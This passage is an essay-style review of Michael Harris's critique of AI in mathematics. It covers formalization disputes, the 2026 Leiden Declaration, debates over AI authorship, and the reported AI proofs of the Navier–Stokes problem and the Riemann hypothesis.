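Correctness was a more serious worry for Tom Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof, completed in 1998, used more than 100,000 lines of code. Emily Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that after four years, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led an eleven-year project to formalize it. Harris correctly remarks that nobody claimed this had made anyone wiser, but the project did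 remove a doubt that human readers could not.

In his 2021 talk, Harris called the validity of proofs "almost always a routine matter for mathematicians". His own record suggests it is less routine than that, since a proof checker would have rejected the main argument of his retracted 1980 article.

Harris and Hales argued about this in July 2026, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Harris was thinking of forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles. He explained in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that he knew he couldn't enforce the ban, but wanted to make the point that people can still decide the future of mathematics. He also considers the formalization of research "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time".

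Hales called the idea irresponsible. By Harris's account, Hales suggested it would set an example that might ultimately allow industry to build bridges that collapse and aircraft that crash. Hales later explained that he had not meant bridges and aircraft literally, and mentioned software bugs that had led, or could have led, to catastrophe.

Harris and Hales agree more than this exchange suggests, because Harris fully accepts that formal methods are important for checking software. They disagree about whether a number theorist's refusal affects that work. No aircraft depends on the local Langlands conjecture, so Hales's argument must be that engineers may find it harder to insist on verified code if eminent mathematicians treat verification as an insult. Harris thought this danger "exceedingly remote". He was convinced that formalized mathematics would instead accompany autonomous weapons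 and mass surveillance. Both could be right, since the same methods can verify the software of an aircraft or a weapon.

Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, defends formalization as a source of understanding. In a passage that Harris quotes, she argues that it reveals "how much 'invisible mathematics' is obscured in a proof on paper". People leave out steps that seem obvious, and formalization forces them to put those steps back. She also uses it in her undergraduate teaching. If she is right, people can learn a good deal by formalizing a proof by hand, but they lose this benefit when a machine does it for them.

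Harris's essay contains a nice example of Riehl's point. He considers an argument that he says has been circulating among mathematicians:

1. People said that AI could never solve Go.
2. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, solved Go.
3. Go is a game.
4. Mathematics is also a game.
5. Therefore AI will solve mathematics.

Harris rewrites this argument in logical symbols and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument lacks the premise that what is true of one game is true of every game. By the same reasoning, a child who has mastered noughts and crosses will master chess. Harris also doubts that mathematics is a game in the relevant sense, but the inference fails even if it is. He concedes that formalism "does its work" here by exposing the missing premise.

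Few people who compare mathematics with Go would call the argument a deduction, though. They might say that AI has repeatedly done what experts thought it couldn't, and that this is evidence about mathematics. The theorems that AI proved in 2026, some of which Harris lists in the same essay, are much better evidence than Go.

### What companies want from mathematics

Harris argues that AI companies are trying to automate mathematics for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Their goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across intellectual work. They regard reasoning as the main hurdle, and mathematics as the purest form of reasoning. A famous theorem is also good publicity, and the prestige brings in investment. Harris writes that Google spent more on AI every ten minutes in 2025 than the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, so the prize money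 can't be the attraction. Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician who has worked with industry, told the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026 that AI labs "are not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity".

All this is plausible, but a theorem is no less true or interesting because a company wanted publicity. A reader made a related point in a comment on Harris's June 2026 post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. The reader thought that mathematics would face major disruption even if the companies gave their tools away, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures.

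The motives matter more when they lead to secrecy. In March 2026 Aletheia, another DeepMind system, proved a theorem in algebraic geometry, and DeepMind presented the proof as completely autonomous. Harris points out that outsiders can't tell how much human work went into training the system. The article introducing Aletheia had 28 authors, about a quarter of them mathematicians.

In January 2026 a firm called Handshake AI emailed people in Harris's department, offering $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. Harris called the offer "a textbook case of alienated labor", using Marx's term for work that belongs to someone else. The results would belong to whichever firm had commissioned the project, and the experts would presumably never learn which firm that was. Harris compares them with workers on Amazon's Mechanical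 Turk, some of whom have earned less than $2 an hour for tasks such as tagging images. Professors would earn a hundred times as much or more, but they wouldn't own the finished product either.

One could object that a professor can easily turn the offer down, and that most paid work is alienated by this standard. Harris might well agree, but he considers mathematics one of the few exceptions and fears losing it. This is the argument from pleasure again, and Davis's question about everyone else's work applies here too.

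Harris also suspects that the hidden work of mathematicians explains much of what AI models can do. The mathematician Tony Feng, who has trained models himself, disagreed in a private message that Harris published in his newsletter. Feng wrote that most academics who collaborate with AI companies only give feedback on the models or work on side projects for fun. When he trained models, he did not pass on any of his own expertise. To a first approximation, he thought, "mathematical intelligence arises naturally out of statistical pattern matching at huge scale".

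Harris contrasted this with an answer from the AI model Claude Fable, which attributed more of the ability to large-scale practice on problems whose answers software can check. But such practice might not require much teaching by mathematicians either. Harris joked that only a philosopher-king with the power of subpoena could settle the matter. If Feng is right, Harris's point about ownership still stands, but mathematicians have little bargaining power because the companies can manage without them.

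### Who decides

Kevin Hartnett, who has written a book about the proof checker Lean, said on a *New York Times* podcast in June 2026 that a "massive exogenous force" was shaking mathematics. Harris objected that the force has a name and pointed to the huge stock market valuations of technology companies. In his newsletter that summer, he wrote that AI is the product of decisions about society and resources made by "a tiny caste" of rich and powerful people. Talking about AI as if it were a natural phenomenon hides those decisions and makes asking for different ones seem futile.

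In *Knowledge Collapse* he adds that mathematicians "have a choice", a phrase from the Leiden Declaration. He mentions two small projects that used AI without depending on commercial products. One had Swiss public funding, and the other used a machine learning program about a hundred lines long, written on a laptop.

These two claims are in some tension. If a tiny caste decides what to build, mathematicians can choose only how to respond, and even that choice may be narrow if their colleagues and competitors use the technology. In the LaTeX example, people could have decided differently, but an individual mathematician today can hardly insist on a typist. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, whom Harris quotes, thinks it is probably best to "face up to the changes that are being thrust upon us" and try to limit the damage.

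### What Harris does not claim

Harris's claims about AI itself are narrower than his tone may suggest. In his opening post he called himself "thoroughly unqualified" to judge whether the industry has produced anything genuinely intelligent or whether its ambitions are realistic. He had no problem with the belief that mechanization is part of the future of mathematics, and questioned only whether it must be all of it. He isn't opposed to computers either. In *Knowledge Collapse* he writes that computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics is still the conjecture that Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer based on computer calculations in the early 1960s.

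Harris calls the vision of a mathematics without mathematicians "logically absurd", but he acknowledges that this conclusion depends on facts about human society and on his own premise that mathematics is a human practice. The conclusion is not a prediction that machines will fail to prove theorems.

In the opening post, Harris says that the stakes of mechanization are existential, by which he means that they concern the nature and self-understanding of mathematics, not human extinction. His June 2026 post does mention extinction. In it he imagines OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reading *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* to children as a parable about AI regulation and warning them that AI will wipe out humanity if the regulation is too soft. The joke is about Altman's obsessions, and Harris doesn't say there whether AI could cause extinction or whether superintelligence is likely.

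The harms he does assert in that post are more immediate. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had written that many people feel language models are fundamentally unethical, and listed their reasons. Harris drops the words "many people feel that" and agrees with every reason: that the models depend on stolen intellectual property and exploited labour, waste natural resources, spread misinformation, deskill workers, stunt students' cognitive development and help concentrate power in ways unhealthy for democracy.

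## The Leiden Declaration and the AI proofs of 2026

Harris, Ursula Martin of Oxford and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University came up with the plan for the Leiden Declaration in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. They decided to hold a workshop in Leiden, where they would all next meet, and to draft a document with a wider group. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the story to the university's newspaper, Cursor, in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*.

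About sixty researchers from ten countries came to the workshop in September 2025. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Harris announced the drafting project to his readers that October. When he posted the press release in Silicon Reckoner (2026), he wrote that the project had taken longer than he expected because the group argued at length about how much the text should cover.

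Sixteen of the participants, Harris among them, wrote the Declaration. Portegies convened the group and looked for points its members could agree on. Some avoided AI completely, while others worked with AI companies or advised governments. Harris recalled in Boston Review that the paragraphs about industry were a compromise. But everyone supported the clause that mathematicians should not help develop technology for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance or undermining democracy.

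The Declaration therefore doesn't reliably reflect Harris's own opinions. He has a low opinion of formalizing research, but Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, two leading figures in formalization, both praised the Declaration in the press release. Peter Scholze also praised it there, and said that he thinks about his mathematics without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text.

The group published the Declaration on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Ulrike Tillmann, then the union's vice president and now its president-elect, wrote in a statement printed in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* that human judgement must guide the future of mathematical research. More than 1,500 people had signed by 8 June, 2,616 by 19 June and more than 3,300 by the end of July.

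### Five values and five threats

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists five values as characteristic of mathematical research and matches each with a threat from AI.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true. | AI produces convincing arguments with errors that are hard to spot, and referees are struggling to keep up. |
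| Named authors take credit for results and answer for their correctness. | Models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and companies have trained many of them on data obtained by exploiting licences or violating copyright. |
| In principle, anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. | Mathematicians may come to depend on commercial models and expensive computing, which not everyone can afford. |
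| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Companies announce results without scientific scrutiny, so people overrate AI and underrate human contributions. |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and methods, and develop understanding and judgement by doing so. | Commercial interests, or whatever the technology happens to do well, may start to decide what they work on. |

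The authors point out that the first threat applies to formalized proofs too. Proof checkers are very good at catching faulty steps, but they can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included 1, the software could accept a proof about the wrong set of numbers.

The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose which tools, prompts and methods they used, cite the human work behind their results, and practise open science. It also asks them to join the public debate, consider the ethical consequences of their work, and withdraw from work that is harmful. It calls on universities and journals to draw up policies on AI, and on institutions to give researchers legal help when they negotiate with companies. It asks governments to regulate the industry and invest in public alternatives to commercial systems, but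 does not call for a ban on AI. Companies that collaborate with mathematicians should, it says, meet the same standards as academic researchers.

Mathematicians and journals can act on much of the Declaration themselves, but they have no obvious way to make companies comply. At the end of July, Harris found no signatory who listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. Google DeepMind appeared once, as the second affiliation of Jarod Alper, one of the Declaration's sixteen authors. Harris concluded from this in Silicon Reckoner that the technology industry is hostile to the Declaration, though he made an exception for the start-up Axiom. Employees might also have stayed away because they didn't want to sign a political statement without their employer's approval.

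### The Erdős problem and the nine mathematicians

Harris had hoped for some time that his colleagues would become more politically engaged. In May 2026, shortly before the Declaration came out, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's announcement included comments by nine prominent mathematicians.

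In *About that Erdős problem*, published in Silicon Reckoner, Harris called these comments a "missed opportunity". He thought AI might be the most consequential political issue of our time, and the nine had said almost nothing about its politics. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and new Nasdaq rules meant that index funds, and therefore many people's pensions, would soon have to buy them. Students had booed speakers at graduation ceremonies, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

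Harris allowed three partial exceptions. Victor Wang came closest to what Harris wanted. Wang noted that the model had probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asked whether mathematicians who put their work online for free mean it to be free for AI as well. He then declined to comment further on where AI was heading. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that the announcement didn't show all the times AI had wrongly claimed to have a proof. Timothy Gowers remarked in parentheses that solving lots of problems might be too expensive, and bad for the environment, unless the models became more efficient.

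Harris said he would borrow his comment from Amanda Ianthe Greene, an environmental policy analyst, who had written that the question is who owns AI, who controls its use and who profits from it.

Harris seems a little hard on the nine. They were commenting on a geometry theorem in a company's own announcement, and most readers would expect them to talk about geometry. But he has a point about the effect, since OpenAI gained nine respected names and faced very few awkward questions. Ochigame asked some of those questions two weeks later in the Declaration's press release, where he said the same result raised deep worries about closed access, attribution, and secrecy about methods and resources.

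### Can an AI be an author?

Portegies presented the Declaration at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that July, and Harris took part in the panel discussion that followed. Terence Tao endorsed the Declaration in a packed public lecture. Harris left thinking it represented "something of a consensus", but two eminent mathematicians both objected to the passage urging mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship" by reserving credit and responsibility for human beings.

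Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration. He explained why in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, saying that concrete disagreement was not the main reason, though he did disagree about authorship. He imagined a future AI that reads the literature, finds problems, solves many of them, and formalizes its solutions so that nobody can seriously doubt them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Tom Hales told Harris at the congress that he was not endorsing the Declaration, partly for the same reason. Gowers and Hales both thought that an AI was already the legitimate author of the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

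OpenAI takes a similar view. In a statement that Harris quotes, the company cites the Declaration but maintains that people who claimed authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". The argument isn't wrong just because OpenAI benefits when its models get the credit.

Harris replied that authorship is a social status, so pure reason can't determine who deserves it. He cited Michel Foucault, who argued that the idea of an author has a history, and Peter Galison, who studied authorship in particle physics. In 1988, a collaboration at Stanford decided, years before its detector made any measurements, that all its physicists would be authors on every physics paper and that its engineers would join them on the first. In 1994, a group at Fermilab near Chicago required its authors to spend twelve hours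 a week working on the experiment. Physicists negotiated these rules, and Harris expects mathematicians to do the same with AI.

He also offered his own criterion, that an author must intend to be one. If a gigantic pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he pointed to the Bhopal disaster. Nobody suggested blaming the Union Carbide tank that leaked the gas, though courts spent decades deciding who was to blame.

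The blocks are not a very good comparison. We might deny that they are an author because they were lucky, whether or not intentions matter. They would never produce a second proof, while AI models now prove one theorem after another. Harris also asks why an autonomous AI would intend to be a mathematician rather than a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer. But an author only has to intend to write the paper, and plenty of students write papers on problems their supervisors chose.

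His political argument is stronger, though he concedes that it can also support the other side, since he calls the position of Gowers and Hales "perfectly valid". Still, a convention can decide who is listed as a paper's author without deciding who found the proof. A journal could accept only human authors, who would answer for the paper, and require them to state when an AI had found the argument. This would fit the Declaration's request for disclosure and meet much of OpenAI's objection. Gowers might reply that nobody needs to answer for a proof that software has checked, but someone still has to vouch that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

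### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these problems in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents showed the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", or develop a singularity, in three dimensions.

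The agents took 88 hours to produce 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. No human had read all of it when Gamburd (2026) responded later that month in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. He proposed that nothing should count as mathematics until a person has understood it and can show someone else why it is true.

Twenty-five Fields medallists had already published their own protest. Tao (2026) regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they had lacked the time to consult as widely as the Leiden group. Gowers declined to sign this statement too, as he explained in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

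The Riemann hypothesis is a more famous problem and closer to Harris's own field. It concerns the Riemann zeta function and implies that the prime numbers are in a certain sense distributed as randomly as possible. In his June essay, Harris wrote that mathematicians who worry about becoming obsolete often imagine an AI proof of this hypothesis as "the point of no return". Many, he wrote, pictured a nightmare in which a million-line proof marks the defeat of human understanding. He was describing other people's fears and didn't say whether or when such a proof would arrive.

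On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis and a generalization of it while "working with Claude", the company's AI model. His proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) said this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. That day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

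Independent mathematicians reported the next day that several different checking programs had accepted the Riemann proof. They also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, which a checker can't judge. So the proof is correct, but nobody can read it. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers grew to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

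In June, Harris had explained why mathematicians wanted a proof so much. Computer calculations had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. But whether or not the primes follow some hidden pattern, there should be a reason, and mathematicians would want to know it. By this standard, Alpöge's proof made a very confident belief certain but left the reason unknown, at least for now.

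Harris does not appear to have published anything about the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs as of early December 2026. His latest known article on AI is his account of the Philadelphia congress.

Others have made arguments similar to Harris's. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and gain insight from it. They think proofs are special because a reader can in principle check one without taking anyone's word for it. No reader can do this with 17 million lines of code. Gamburd's proposed rule conflicts with Harris's early promise not to declare that anything "is not mathematics", but Harris himself had come close to breaking that promise in June by insisting that understanding be freely available.

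By contrast, the British mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares the proof to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played to the astonishment of experts in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

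Yates also noted that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these are now theorems, because their proofs need the hypothesis only to be true, whether or not anyone understands why it is. This makes "empty triumph" sound like an exaggeration. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but an AI might supply it later by finding a proof that people can read, which would answer their objection and further strengthen Yates's claim.

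The proof has also made the authorship dispute a practical matter, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has a prize for the Riemann hypothesis too. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). As of 4 December, the institute had not decided whether to pay.
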